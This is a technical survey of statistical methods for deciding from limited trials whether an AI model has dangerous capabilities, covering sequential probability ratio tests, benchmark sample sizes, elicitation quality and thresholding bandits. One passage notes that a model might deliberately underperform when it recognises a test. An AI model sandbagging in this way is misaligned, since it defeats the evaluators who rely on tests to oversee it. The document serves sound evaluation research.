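The theorem covers only the two rates the tester named, but a real model may well have a true rate of 5%. At that rate, failures raise the ratio about as fast as successes lower it. At 5.03% the average step is zero, and the ratio moves at random until it reaches one of the boundaries.

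The formula for the average length also fails here because it divides zero by zero. In *Some Improvements in Setting Limits for the Expected Number of Observations*, Wald acknowledged that his earlier limits were of little practical value near this point and derived better ones. For the 10%-against-2% test, adding up the sequences again gives an average of about 77 trials at a true rate of 5.03%, fewer than the fixed design's 89. However, about 31% of tests are still undecided after 89 trials, and roughly one in twenty goes past 200.

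Wald's test clears a model that succeeds 5% of the time in 54% of tests and raises an alarm in the other 46%. If the policy's threshold is 10%, all of these alarms are false. The 46% rate doesn't violate the test's guarantee, which limits false alarms to 5% only for models that succeed at most 2% of the time, but it may surprise a developer whose model succeeds 5% of the time. Raising the acceptable rate from 2% to 5% would extend the guarantee to such models, but by Wald's formula it would also raise the average number of trials for a model at the acceptable rate from 52 to about 159.

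A cap on the number of trials prevents endless tests. According to TU Berlin, a cap of at least twice the average test length usually has little effect on the error rates, even if the tester forces a verdict at the cap. If the tester reports "undecided" instead, a cap of 110 trials leaves about 7% of tests undecided for a model at 2% and about 22% for one at 5%.

A more thorough solution is to design the test for true rates between the two it is meant to distinguish. The *Kiefer–Weiss problem* is to find the test that minimizes the largest average length across all true rates. Novikov, Novikov and Farkhshatov (2021), in *A computational approach to the Kiefer-Weiss problem*, solved it numerically for success-or-failure trials over a wide range of rates and error levels, and published the code.

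The statistician Gary Lorden devised a simpler approximation, the 2-SPRT, which compares a middle rate with each of the two outer ones. With 5% in the middle, the tester clears the model once the results are at least 20 times as likely at a rate of 5% as at 10%, and raises an alarm once they are at least 20 times as likely at 5% as at 2%. By Ville's inequality, both error probabilities are then at most 5%. Even a model that fails every trial needs 56 trials to be cleared, instead of 35, but the test never lasts longer than 166 trials, whatever the true rate. A tester could reduce both the 56 and the 166 by lowering the threshold of 20, which is stricter than necessary.

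Software has been an obstacle. Stepanov and Novikov (2026), in *Separating Statistical Inference from Experimental Runtime*, found no packaged version of the 2-SPRT, and most of the open-source sequential tests they surveyed require the complete data at once, which defeats the purpose of a test designed to stop early. They wrote an open Python version that takes one result at a time and can save its state, so a tester can pause and resume an evaluation that lasts days. Once the test reaches a verdict, later results can't change it, which is useful when trials run in parallel and some finish after the boundary has been crossed.

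### How rare a capability can be before testing fails

Both 10% and 2% are large rates for a catastrophe. If a tester clears a model only when it fails all n trials, a model with true success rate p will be wrongly cleared with probability (1 − p)ⁿ. Keeping this below 5% requires n to be about 3/p, which medical statisticians call the rule of three. Sequential tests also need more trials as the rates shrink. If both rates in the Wald example were ten times smaller, at 1% and 0.2%, clearance would take at least 366 straight failures instead of 35.

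Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, asks what this means for safety benchmarks, where the "success" is a harmful answer to a test prompt. Kaur compares a model whose harm rate is p with one whose rate is half that, and calculates how far a clean result should shift the odds between them. The likelihood ratio after n clean trials is

[(1 − p)/(1 − p/2)]ⁿ.

For 520 prompts and a harm rate of 0.1%, this is 0.77. Someone who thought the two possibilities equally likely would move only from 50% to about 43% for the worse one. The number of clean trials needed for a given shift grows as 1/p:

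| Hazardous rate | To halve the odds | To keep false clearance below 5% | To cut the odds tenfold |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 138 | 299 | 458 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 1,386 | 2,995 | 4,602 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 13,862 | 29,956 | 46,049 |
| 1 in 100,000 | 138,629 | 299,572 | 460,514 |

For a budget of 100,000 independent trials, Kaur puts the boundary at a rate of about 1.4 × 10⁻⁵, or 1 in 72,000. Below that rate, even a clean result can't halve the odds.

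The location of the boundary depends on how large a reduction in the odds the tester requires and which safer model is used for comparison. Halving the odds is a weak standard for clearing a model of a catastrophic capability, and requiring a tenfold reduction would move the boundary to about 4.6 × 10⁻⁵. Kaur's safer model also still succeeds half as often as the dangerous one, which makes the two hard to tell apart. If the alternative is a model that never succeeds, the boundary for halving the odds drops to about 0.7 × 10⁻⁵. The 1/p growth holds under all of these choices.

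A budget of 100,000 trials is realistic for short prompts but not for agents attacking a simulated network. At $50 per run, the cost of the fastest run on AISI's Zero Energy range, 100,000 runs would cost $5 million. At the $1,000 per attempt that Anthropic allowed in 2023, they would cost $100 million. With 300 runs, Kaur's boundary is at about 0.5%, so for expensive tasks "rare" includes rates that many people would consider quite high.

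Whether a rate that low matters depends on how often someone will try. An attacker breaking into a network knows when an attempt has worked and can keep trying until one does. If a tester runs n clean trials and applies the usual 5% standard, the test rules out only rates at which n attempts would have more than a 95% chance of at least one success. An attacker who makes as many attempts as the tester did could therefore still have up to a 95% chance of succeeding. To show that an attacker with 1,000 attempts has at most a 10% chance of succeeding even once, the tester needs about 28,400 clean trials. This ratio of about 28 trials per attempt is the same for any number of attempts.

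Kaur also defends benchmarks against the view that they are nearly worthless, arguing that above a certain harm rate a clean result is stronger evidence than a single harmful answer. At a harm rate of 1% and 520 prompts, it is 1.4 times as strong. This is correct but easy to misread, because both results favour the safer model. The more dangerous model should produce about five harmful answers in 520 and the safer one between two and three, so, as Kaur acknowledges, even a single harmful answer favours the safer one. If the question is whether a model can produce the harmful output at all, one reproducible harmful answer proves that it can, while no number of harmless answers proves that it can't.

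Of the eight public test suites the paper audits, seven have the 299 prompts needed to certify that a single model's harm rate is below 1%, but none has enough to certify a rate below 0.1%. A model with a harm rate of 0.1% would give no harmful responses 59% of the time on AdvBench, a widely used set of 520 harmful requests. Certifying a rate below 1 in 100,000 would require about 140 times as many prompts as the largest suite, which has 2,100.

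Comparing two models is harder than certifying one. If one model has a harm rate of 1% and the other has a rate of 0.5%, the suites would detect the difference 15% to 59% of the time. A tester would need about 3,700 prompts per model to detect it 80% of the time.

The audit's sample-size arithmetic applies to dangerous-capability tests, but its finding that seven of eight suites are big enough at 1% does not. Kaur assumed the harm rates and used only the size of each suite. One of the eight, XSTest, measures whether models refuse harmless requests, and another, SafetyBench, is a multiple-choice test.

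### Better elicitation or more trials

Kaur proposes getting past the boundary by making each trial more informative. Suppose an elicitation procedure succeeds with probability q₁ on a hazardous model and q₀ on an acceptable one. After n independent failures, the likelihood ratio is [(1 − q₁)/(1 − q₀)]ⁿ, so the evidence depends on the gap between the two rates. In Kaur's example, a team of experts would succeed against 90% of hazardous models and 10% of acceptable ones, so one failed campaign would divide the odds that a model is hazardous by nine. A benchmark with success rates of 0.1% and 0.05% per prompt would need about 4,400 failed prompts in a row to do the same.

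Those rates are invented for illustration, and the formula supports a more modest rule. As long as both success rates stay small, elicitation that multiplies them by ten makes each failure about ten times as informative, which has about the same effect as running ten times as many trials. Better elicitation is therefore more cost-effective than more trials only if it raises the cost per trial by less than a factor of ten.

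Barnett and Thiergart (2024), in *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do*, describe how GPT-4 Turbo, a 2023 model, at first exploited only 5% of the buffer-overflow flaws (a common kind of memory error) in a cybersecurity benchmark. Project Naptime then gave the same model better tools and instructions, and it exploited 71% of the flaws with one attempt per flaw and all of them with several.

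To see at least one success from a hazardous model like this one with 95% probability, a tester would need 59 trials on randomly drawn flaws with the old set-up and three with the new one. The 59 trials would still have left the tester with the wrong idea of the danger, and more trials with the old set-up would only have measured the 5% success rate more precisely. Wald's test of 10% against 2% would have cleared the model about half the time, and a longer test would have cleared it almost always. Against a threshold of 10%, clearing the model would have been correct for the old set-up but badly wrong for anyone who had the new tools.

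Kaur is right that improving elicitation should come first when there is reason to think the current set-up is weak, though the efficiency argument is the lesser reason. Once the elicitation is as strong as a realistic attacker's, running more trials should come first, since the remaining doubt is whether there were enough of them.

Stronger elicitation can also fail to distinguish hazardous models from acceptable ones. If a procedure succeeds against 90% of hazardous models and 85% of acceptable ones, five failed campaigns in a row provide slightly less evidence than one failure by the experts in the first example. This is why Kaur objects to reporting attack success rates alone. The number of prompts can also misrepresent the amount of evidence, because a hundred probes that build on one another are correlated and count as a single trial.

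The example leaves out the work of estimating q₁ and q₀. Kaur recommends a positive control, a model known to have the capability, and reports that almost no laboratory publishes how often its procedure succeeds on one. To show at the 5% level that q₁ is at least 90%, the experts would have to succeed in all 29 of 29 campaigns against the control. To show that q₀ is at most 10%, they would have to fail in all 29 of 29 campaigns against an acceptable model. The single decisive campaign therefore requires 58 earlier ones, although a laboratory could reuse those results for later models as long as the controls still resembled those models.

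Barnett and Thiergart doubt that such testing can establish an upper limit on a model's capabilities, because nobody has a principled way to tell when elicitation is as good as it could be. A model might also underperform deliberately when it recognises a test, which would make its failures weaker evidence than the formulas imply. For misuse by people, Barnett and Thiergart accept in principle a lower standard, which requires evaluators to be better than attackers at eliciting the capability. They consider this feasible against amateurs, much harder against states, and nearly impossible once attackers have the model's weights and can use the same tools.

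## Sorting every task in a suite: the thresholding bandit

Wald's test gives a verdict on one task, while a thresholding bandit must give one for each of K tasks, with unknown success rates p₁ to p_K. *An optimal algorithm for the Thresholding Bandit Problem* (Locatelli, Gutzeit and Carpentier, 2016) compares this to an exam, which everyone who reaches the pass mark passes. The more familiar bandit problem of finding the single best arm is like a contest. Capability thresholds work like exams because a model that can both break into networks and write worms is a concern on both counts, whichever it does better.

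The invented model from earlier succeeds on 2%, 8%, 15%, 60% and 90% of trials on five tasks. With τ at 10%, the correct verdicts are "below" for the first two tasks and "above" for the other three.

### Spending a fixed budget on the close calls

Locatelli and colleagues studied a tester with a fixed budget of T trials. Their algorithm, APT (Anytime Parameter-free Thresholding), tries every task once and then gives each task an index:

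√Nₐ × (|p̂ₐ − τ| + ε).

Here Nₐ is the number of trials of task a so far, p̂ₐ is its observed success rate, and ε is half the width of an indifference zone around τ. The tester runs the next trial on the task with the smallest index. When the budget runs out, the tester declares "above" for every task whose observed rate is at least τ.

Suppose the invented model has had ten trials on each task and succeeded 0, 1, 2, 6 and 9 times. With ε = 0, the indices are 0.32, 0, 0.32, 1.58 and 2.53. The next trial therefore goes to the second task, whose observed rate is exactly 10%.

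Tasks near the threshold need more trials because their chance of being misjudged falls more slowly. If Δₐ is the distance between a task's true rate and τ, the chance of misjudging it after Nₐ trials falls roughly as exp(−2NₐΔₐ²). One wrong verdict makes the whole list wrong, so most of the risk comes from the task with the smallest NₐΔₐ². The best plan keeps this product equal across tasks by giving each one trials in proportion to 1/Δₐ². For the invented model, 82% of the budget would go to the 8% task, 13% to the 15% task, 5% to the 2% task and almost nothing to the other two.

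In simulations with ten tasks, 500 trials and a 50% threshold, the only methods that beat APT were given the difficulty of the problem in advance. One of these did no better than uniform sampling when its tuning parameter was badly set.

Later work changed the goal from getting the whole list right to keeping the number of wrong verdicts low. Tao, Blanco and colleagues (2019), in *Thresholding Bandit with Optimal Aggregate Regret*, showed that uniform sampling may need a budget on the order of K times that of the best method. They also found that APT is sensitive to ε. If ε is too small, one nearly undecidable task can use up the budget, and if it is too large, APT gives too few trials to tasks that it could have settled. Ouhamma, Degenne and colleagues, in *Online Sign Identification*, calculated that a tester who knew all the distances in advance would skip the tasks closest to the threshold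 and use the trials on the others. They proved that a real tester can't do this, because telling a hopeless task from a hard one takes many trials.

A fixed budget is a problem for safety decisions because the tester can't tell what error level a given budget guarantees. For success-or-failure trials, Locatelli and colleagues bound APT's error probability by an expression that falls roughly as exp(−T/16H), where H is the sum of 1/Δₐ² over the tasks. Apart from constants, no algorithm can improve on this bound. But H depends on the rates that the tester is trying to judge.

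The constants are also large. H is about 3,060 for the invented model, and the formula guarantees a 5% error level only after about 565,000 trials. Ouhamma and colleagues improved the exponent by a factor of eight, but the guarantee still requires roughly 100,000 trials. APT would probably do well with far fewer, but the tester could not prove it.

### The least that any method can use

Under fixed confidence, theory can say how many trials any valid method must use on average.

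The calculation needs a measure of how quickly results reveal that a rate is p and not q. This is the *relative entropy* between two success-or-failure distributions:

kl(p, q) = p ln(p/q) + (1 − p) ln((1 − p)/(1 − q)).

It is the average amount that one trial adds to the logarithm of the likelihood ratio in favour of p when p is the true rate. (The average step of 0.0513 in Wald's test was kl(2%, 10%).)

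Suppose a procedure gets the whole list right at least 95% of the time, whatever the true rates. Suppose also that a second model has the same rates as the invented one, except that its rate on the 8% task is just above 10%. The procedure must classify this task as below the threshold in at least 95% of tests of the original model and at most 5% of tests of the second. The two models have the same rates on the other four tasks, so only trials of the 8% task provide evidence to distinguish them, at an average of kl(8%, 10%) = 0.00237 per trial.

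The amount of evidence needed follows from a general principle: a verdict is a summary of the data, and no summary can separate two models better than the data themselves. A verdict that is 95% likely for one model and 5% likely for the other carries evidence of kl(5%, 95%) = 2.65. Garivier and Kaufmann (2016), in *Optimal Best Arm Identification with Fixed Confidence*, call this result the transportation lemma. It builds on a change-of-distribution argument in *On the Complexity of Best Arm Identification in Multi-Armed Bandit Models* (2014). Applied to one task at a time, it gives

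(average trials of task a) × kl(pₐ, τ) ≥ kl(δ, 1 − δ).

As δ shrinks, the right-hand side approaches ln(1/δ). To leading order, then, task a needs ln(1/δ)/kl(pₐ, τ) trials, and the suite needs the sum over its tasks. For δ = 5%, ln(1/δ) is 3.00, which gives these figures:

| True rate | kl(pₐ, 10%) | Trials needed | Share of the total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 0.0513 | 58 | 4% |
| 8% | 0.00237 | 1,265 | 80% |
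| 15% | 0.0122 | 245 | 16% |
| 60% | 0.751 | 4 | 0.3% |
| 90% | 1.758 | 2 | 0.1% |

The total is about 1,570 trials. Sampling all five tasks equally until the last one was settled would instead take 1,265 trials per task, or about 6,320 in total.

Many bandit methods use only the fact that scores lie between 0 and 1, which replaces kl(pₐ, τ) in the formula with the smaller quantity 2Δₐ². For the invented model, that would raise the total from 1,570 to about 4,590. The increase is largest when the rates are far from 50%, as they are near a 10% threshold.

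### A procedure that settles one task at a time

The procedure requires a statistic for each task and a boundary that stays valid however often the tester checks the results. The natural statistic is Nₐ × kl(p̂ₐ, τ), the logarithm of how many times more likely the results are at the observed rate than at the threshold.

The tester can't simply stop when this reaches ln(1/δ). The observed rate is by definition the one that fits the results best, so the comparison always flatters it. The boundary has to be higher, and the gambler who spreads the stake evenly over all alternative rates shows by how much. That gambler's money against the rate τ reaches 1/δₐ exactly when

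Nₐ × kl(p̂ₐ, τ) ≥ ln(1/δₐ) + ln[(Nₐ + 1) × Bₐ],

where δₐ is the error level for task a and Bₐ is the binomial probability of getting exactly the observed number of successes in Nₐ trials if the true rate is p̂ₐ. The last term is the price of looking after every trial without knowing the true rate. It grows slowly, at about half the logarithm of Nₐ.

The full procedure is then:

1. Before testing, fix the tasks, the elicitation, τ and δ, and divide δ among the tasks. The Bonferroni correction gives each of the five tasks δₐ = 1%.
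2. Run a trial of any task that is still unsettled, for example by taking them in turn.
3. Update that task's observed rate, statistic and boundary.
4. If the statistic has reached the boundary, declare "above" if the observed rate is higher than τ and "below" if it is lower. Stop testing that task.
5. Repeat from step 2 until every task has a verdict. If a cap on trials comes first, report the remaining tasks as undecided.

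A verdict on a task can be wrong only if the confidence sequence has excluded the task's true rate, which happens with probability at most 1%. Adding these probabilities over the five tasks gives at most a 5% chance of any error in the list.

The tester can use all the results so far to choose which task to test next. *Mixture Martingales Revisited with Applications to Sequential Tests and Confidence Intervals* (Kaufmann and Koolen, 2018) explains why. In betting terms, a gambler's money on one task doesn't change while the tester samples another, so the game remains fair under any sampling rule.

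Under this procedure, three straight successes are enough to classify the 90% task. A task that the model never completes takes 87 failures to classify, about twice the 44 needed at the same error level when the tester checks the results only once. If each task's observed success rate stayed at its true rate, the five tasks would take about 160, 3,850, 650, 8 and 3 trials, or about 4,670 in total.

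That is three times the theoretical figure. At 3,850 trials, the boundary for the 8% task is 9.1, of which 4.6 is ln(1/δₐ) and 4.5 is the correction for checking the results continuously. The theoretical figure used only 3.0 because it left out both this correction and the division of δ.

The tester doesn't have to divide δ equally among the tasks. To leading order, testing the invented model takes about 2,420 trials with an equal split and about 1,890 with the best split, which gives each task a share of δ proportional to the trials it needs. The 8% task then gets about 4 of the 5 percentage points. The tester has to fix the shares before the first trial, but results from an earlier model may suggest which tasks will be close to the threshold.

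### Track-and-Stop and the small role of ordering

Garivier and Kaufmann developed their algorithm, Track-and-Stop, to find the best arm, but it turns the lower bound into a method for a wide class of questions about arms. For a question with one correct answer, an *alternative* is any set of success rates that would change the answer. The lower bound depends on the alternative that is hardest to rule out, and some division of the trials among the arms makes this worst case as easy as possible to rule out.

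The tester doesn't know the true rates, so after each trial Track-and-Stop calculates the ideal division for the observed rates. It then samples the arm furthest behind its ideal share. But if any arm has had fewer than about √t of the t trials so far, it samples that arm first. Without this forced exploration, a few misleading early results could leave an arm with too few trials to correct them. Testing stops when the results rule out every alternative to the current answer by a sufficient margin.

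Garivier and Kaufmann proved that the average number of trials approaches the lower bound as δ goes to zero. Kaufmann and Koolen extended the method to other questions about the arms. For a thresholding bandit, the nearest alternative moves a single task across τ, so the ideal share of trials for each task is proportional to 1/kl(pₐ, τ). On the invented model, Track-and-Stop's target share for the 8% task would be 80% of the trials.

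The five-step procedure reaches nearly the same shares without calculating them. It drops the easy tasks once they are settled, so the hard ones get most of the trials. The order of testing does not affect the total, because every task must be settled and the number of trials it needs depends only on its own results. When tasks are independent and each needs a verdict, the saving comes almost entirely from stopping them separately. Under the same boundary, sampling all five tasks until the last was settled would take about 19,250 trials, compared with 4,670 with separate stopping.

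*On Elimination Strategies for Bandit Fixed-Confidence Identification* (Tirinzoni and Degenne, 2022) makes a more general case for elimination. The usual stopping rule waits until the evidence rules out all alternatives at once. Their rule eliminates groups of alternatives one by one and doesn't revisit them. With the same sampling rule and boundary, it never stops later than the usual rule. In their experiments, which included thresholding bandits, elimination cut computing time a lot and the number of samples by less. Their method also avoids listing every possible answer, which matters because 50 tasks have 2⁵⁰ (more than a quadrillion) possible combinations of verdicts.

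The order of testing does matter if testing might end early. If the tester takes the invented model's tasks in turn, the 90%, 60%, 2% and 15% tasks would be settled, in that order, after about 1,470 trials in total. Testing can end there if the policy depends only on whether at least three tasks are above 10%, as in one reading of Anthropic's 2023 threshold. A rule like APT's would have used most of those trials on the 8% task, whose result doesn't affect that decision.

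An agent's run may take hours, so testers prefer to run many at once and look at the results in batches. *The Batch Complexity of Bandit Pure Exploration* (Tuynman and Degenne, 2025) gives an algorithm for this setting. It samples tasks uniformly until it has a rough estimate of the rates, then runs a large batch divided among the tasks in calculated proportions. The number of batches grows only with the logarithm of the problem's difficulty.

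A simpler option is to use the five-step procedure but check each task only after 10, 20, 40 trials and so on. The boundary holds at all times, so it also holds at these checks. If the observed rate stayed at 8%, the 8% task would need ten checks and 5,120 trials instead of 3,850.

Tuynman and Degenne also show the limits of a guarantee that holds only as δ goes to zero. They tested a batched Track-and-Stop at δ = 5% on the related problem of deciding only whether the lowest of several means is below the threshold. On a hard case with means of 0.5 and 0.6 and a threshold of 0.6, Track-and-Stop needed many samples on average, while their own algorithm did not.

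### Making the boundary less conservative

Since the boundary accounts for much of the gap between 1,570 and 4,670 trials, a better one could save more than any sampling rule. *Peeking with PEAK* (2024) compares boundaries in a simulation where the tester labelled four arms as above or below 0.5, using success-or-failure data. The average number of samples needed to label all four ranged from 1,678 with the paper's own rule, PEAK, to 4,796 with its baseline, and a rule based on hedged bets took 2,241. With graded scores, however, the hedged rule was the fastest, at 479 samples compared with 726 for PEAK, so the best choice depends on how the tester scores the trials.

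In theory, a boundary that allows continuous looking needs to grow only as the logarithm of the logarithm of the number of trials. Kaufmann and Koolen built boundaries with this growth, and the law of the iterated logarithm rules out anything slower. At realistic sample sizes, however, such a boundary can still be higher than one that grows faster. Tuynman and Degenne give an explicit boundary of this type for a broad class of data. For one task at a 1% error level, it is about 12.1 after 3,850 trials, while the boundary for the evenly spread stake is 9.1. Tuynman and Degenne's boundary becomes lower only after tens of millions of trials.

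Spreading the stake therefore suits evaluations well. *Time-uniform, nonparametric, nonasymptotic confidence sequences* (2018) includes a family of such boundaries for success-or-failure data, which lets the tester concentrate the stake on the more plausible rates. *Nonparametric iterated-logarithm extensions of the sequential generalized likelihood ratio test* (2020) gives a more general reason to spread the stake, because for any boundary in a broad class based on likelihood ratios, the tester can construct a mixture of bets that always stops at least as early.

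Recent work has made valid boundaries easier to find. For the best-arm problem, Garivier and Kaufmann proved that a boundary of ln(2t(K − 1)/δ) after t trials is high enough. In their simulations, a much lower boundary, ln((ln t + 1)/δ), also made fewer errors than allowed, but they could not prove it valid. *A General Framework for E-process Stopping Rules in Best-Arm Identification* removes the need for a new proof each time. The tester instead has to design a good e-process against the alternatives, and stops when it passes a fixed level. That level is 1/δ when one set of parameters determines all the arms and (K − 1)/δ when the arms are unrelated.

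Controlling several sources of error together can also lower a boundary. *Best Arm Identification with Unknown Post-Action Context Distribution* (2026) studies a problem where the tester must estimate two kinds of unknown quantity at once. It uses a joint boundary for both, which reduces the leading confidence term to ln(1/δ), the smallest possible under the lower bound.

*Exploration in the Limit* (Cho and Kallus, 2026) presents a best-arm method with a weaker error guarantee. The method never stops before a minimum number of samples, and its error rate is guaranteed to be at most δ only in the limit as that minimum grows. In the paper's experiments, it used up to 33% fewer samples than existing methods while keeping its error rate within δ. The weaker guarantee is less attractive when successes are rare, because large-sample approximations tend to be poor with so few of them. For a model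 with a 2% success rate, a minimum of 100 trials would contain only two successes on average. When a false clearance would have serious consequences, the exact guarantee is probably worth the extra trials.

### Capping the cost of a close call

The 8% task is expensive to sort with any boundary. At the $1,000 per attempt that Anthropic allowed in 2023, it would cost $3.85 million to run the 3,850 trials needed to establish that a success rate is 8% and not 10%. A task at 9.9% would cost hundreds of times more. Few policies need such precision, so it makes sense to use an indifference zone.

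Locatelli and colleagues place the zone symmetrically around the threshold, from τ − ε to τ + ε. With ε at three percentage points, either verdict is acceptable for a task whose rate is between 7% and 13%. To clear a task, the tester now needs to show only that its rate is below 13%. For the 8% task, this replaces kl(8%, 10%) with kl(8%, 13%), and the leading-order number of trials falls from 1,265 to 238. APT adds ε to the observed distance from the threshold because the relevant distance is the one to the far edge of the zone. To leading order, no task now needs more than about 580 trials.

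The symmetrical zone has an obvious drawback for safety, since it allows the tester to clear a model with a success rate of 12%. A cautious policy can put the whole zone below the threshold, from 4% to 10%, say. The tester then clears a task only on evidence that its rate is below 10%, and raises an alarm on evidence that it is above 4%. As in Wald's test, the policy names one rate as hazardous and a lower one as acceptable. With the five-step procedure at a 1% error level per task, and observed rates that match the true ones, the cost changes as follows:

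| True rate | Trials with no zone | Trials with a zone from 4% to 10% | Usual verdict with the zone |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 160 | 160 | below |
| 8% | 3,850 | 500 | above |
| 15% | 650 | 72 | above |
| 60% | 8 | 5 | above |
| 90% | 3 | 2 | above |
| Total | 4,670 | 740 | |

With the zone, the test needs fewer trials, but it raises an alarm on the 8% task, which is wrong by the original 10% standard and allowed by the new one. The zone also limits the length of the test. After about 1,200 trials of a task, the confidence sequence is too narrow to contain both 4% and 10%, so the test must have been able to give one of the two verdicts by then. A developer who objects to alarms at 8% can choose a narrower zone, which requires more trials.

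An indifference zone complicates Track-and-Stop, because a task inside the zone has two acceptable verdicts. The algorithm can then switch between different ideal divisions of the trials, and their average may not be ideal for either verdict. *Optimal Thresholding Linear Bandit* (Ochoa Rivera and Tewari, 2024) shows that for the kind of thresholding problem it studies, averages of ideal divisions are also ideal, so the algorithm still works. The five-step procedure avoids the complication because it never calculates a division.

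### When one task tells the tester about another

Real tasks often require some of the same skills, so a trial of one task can provide information about others. A model that can exploit one database flaw, for example, can probably exploit a similar one. We have so far assumed no such connection between tasks, and a method that uses it may need fewer trials.

Ochoa Rivera and Tewari assume a *linear model*, in which known features describe each task and the average result is a weighted sum of those features. The weights are unknown but the same for all tasks, so every trial helps to estimate them. They derive a lower bound and a version of Track-and-Stop that reaches it as δ goes to zero. The algorithm concentrates on the trials that most reduce uncertainty about tasks near the threshold, and these may be trials of other tasks.

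If three tasks are evenly spaced in difficulty, then under a linear model the middle task's average result is halfway between the other two. If the results are equally noisy, 50 trials of each outer task estimate the middle average as precisely as 100 trials of the middle task. They also provide information about the outer tasks, so testing the middle task directly is wasteful, and choosing what to test next does save trials in this case.

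The guarantee now depends on the model being right. If the middle task needs a skill that the outer tasks do not, no number of trials on the outer tasks will reveal it, and the tester may reach the wrong verdict with high confidence. Ochoa Rivera and Tewari also assume normally distributed noise, which describes successes and failures poorly when the rates are close to 0% or 100%.

A weaker assumption is that the tasks have a known order of difficulty, so the model's success rate never falls as the tasks get easier. *Thresholding bandits* with this structure come from medicine, where researchers look for a suitable dose of a drug. *Thresholding Bandit for Dose-ranging* (2017) derives lower bounds for finding a single dose, with and without the ordering. *Threshold-Based Optimal Arm Selection in Monotonic Bandits* (2025) includes the search for the first arm whose average reaches the threshold.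 In an ordered suite, finding that arm gives a verdict on every task.

Ordering helps little with the invented model. Once the tester knows that the 8% task is below the threshold and the 15% task is above it, the other three verdicts follow. But those three tasks needed only 64 of the 1,570 trials, so skipping them cuts the trials by only 4%. The rest went to the two tasks nearest the threshold, which still have to be tested. Ordering would help more in a large suite. Another 40 tasks with success rates of 2% would add about 2,300 trials without the ordering and none with it.

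The order may not hold for every model. Test designers often rank tasks by how long they take a human expert, but a model can complete a task that experts find hard and then fail one that they find easy. A tester who relies on the order can use some of the saved trials to check it, by testing a few of the tasks that were classified without being tested.

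## Finding out whether any task is above the threshold

Many safety decisions don't require a verdict on every task. If a policy calls for stricter safeguards as soon as a model is above the threshold on one task, the tester can stop after finding one such task. Clearing the model still requires a verdict on every task.

### Why clearance costs more than an alarm

Kaufmann, Koolen and Garivier (2018), in *Sequential Test for the Lowest Mean*, worked out the minimum number of trials needed to reach each answer. If some task is above the threshold, the tester needs, to leading order, only enough trials to confirm that the task with the highest success rate is above it. If none is, the tester has to show that every task is below the threshold, and the total is the sum of the trials needed for each task.

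The five tasks in the earlier invented example, where the model's success rates are 2%, 8%, 15%, 60% and 90%, form a suite of the first kind. With τ at 10% and δ at 5%, confirming that the 90% task is above τ takes about two trials, compared with about 1,570 for sorting all five tasks.

For a suite of the second kind, take a weaker model that never succeeds at more than 5% on any task:

| True rate | Trials needed to leading order | Trials when checking after each one |
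|---|---|---|
| 0% | 28 | 69 |
| 1% | 42 | 93 |
| 2% | 58 | 126 |
| 3% | 82 | 176 |
| 5% | 179 | 395 |
| Total | about 390 | about 860 |

The last column uses the boundary from the gambler who spreads the stake evenly, and assumes that observed rates match the true ones. Each task gets the full 5% error level, because a single verdict that every task is below the threshold needs no correction for the number of tasks. Dividing δ among the five tasks would raise the total to about 1,090 for no benefit. Alarms do need a correction, because any of the five tasks could set off a false one. The stopping rules of Kaufmann and colleagues accordingly use the undivided error level to clear the suite and a divided one to raise the alarm.

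Each task added to the suite therefore makes it more expensive to clear a model. At $1,000 per attempt, clearing the weaker model would cost about $860,000, and each extra task with a 2% success rate would add $126,000. Ruling out dangerous tasks may require a far larger budget than finding one.

The order of testing also matters here, unlike when every task needs a verdict, because trials of any task other than the dangerous one are unnecessary. Suppose a suite has 50 tasks, one with a success rate of 30% and the others at 2%. Confirming the 30% task takes about 20 trials to leading order, but a tester who takes the tasks in turn would run nearly 1,000 trials to get those 20. A good sampling rule is meant to avoid most of the other trials without the tester knowing in advance which task is dangerous.

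### Good arm identification

In *Good Arm Identification via Bandit Feedback*, Kano, Honda and colleagues (2017) call an arm "good" if its average is at or above the threshold. They had product recommendations and drug doses in mind, but in a dangerous-capability evaluation, the good arms are the dangerous tasks. The tester names each good arm as soon as the evidence allows and stops once no good arms remain.

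At each step the tester can run the most promising task again, to become more confident that it is above the threshold, or try another that might be easier to confirm. Kano and colleagues call this the dilemma of confidence, and their algorithm is HDoC, a "hybrid algorithm for the dilemma of confidence". For K tasks it works as follows:

1. Run one trial of each task.
2. For every task still under test, calculate p̂ₐ + √(ln t / 2Nₐ), where p̂ₐ is the observed success rate, Nₐ is the number of trials of that task and t is the number of trials so far. Run the task with the highest value.
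3. Calculate the interval p̂ₐ ± √(ln(4KNₐ²/δ) / 2Nₐ) for that task.
4. If the whole interval is at or above τ, name the task and stop testing it. If the whole interval is below τ, stop testing it without naming it.
5. Repeat from step 2 until no task is left, or until the first named task if the policy needs only one.

Suppose that two trials of each of the first invented model's tasks have produced 0, 0, 0, 1 and 2 successes. The values in step 2 are 0.76 for the first three tasks, 1.26 for the fourth and 1.76 for the fifth, so HDoC runs the fifth again. If that task keeps succeeding, it stays in the lead, and HDoC names it after its sixth straight success, on the 14th trial overall. (The evenly spread stake would have needed only three straight successes, so HDoC's interval is rather wide.)

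HDoC is a hybrid because it uses a small margin of uncertainty to choose which task to test and a much larger one to judge whether that task is above the threshold. The small margin lets it focus early on a promising task. Because the judgment uses only the large margin, a poor choice of task wastes trials but does not raise the error rate.

The guarantee holds for any number λ of dangerous tasks that a policy might require. If at least λ tasks are above the threshold, then with probability at most δ, HDoC names fewer than λ tasks or includes one below the threshold among the first λ it names. If fewer than λ are above the threshold, it names λ or more with probability at most δ. For λ = 3, confirming the three highest tasks of the first invented model takes about 250 trials to leading order.

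As δ shrinks, the number of trials HDoC runs on other tasks grows only as ln ln(1/δ), while the number needed to confirm the named tasks grows as ln(1/δ). Kano and colleagues found that the trials on other tasks were still not negligible at error levels of 5% and 0.5%.

Their simulations show how much depends on the sampling rule. In one, ten tasks had success rates of 10% (three tasks), 35%, 45%, 55%, 65% and 90% (three tasks), with a threshold of 50% and δ at 5%. All the methods used HDoC's intervals and differed only in how they chose the next task. The averages over 1,000 runs were:

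| Sampling rule | Trials to name the first task | Trials to sort all ten |
|---|---|---|
| HDoC | 114 | 10,264 |
| Highest upper confidence limit | 134 | 10,258 |
| APT, which favours tasks near the threshold | 6,068 | 10,243 |

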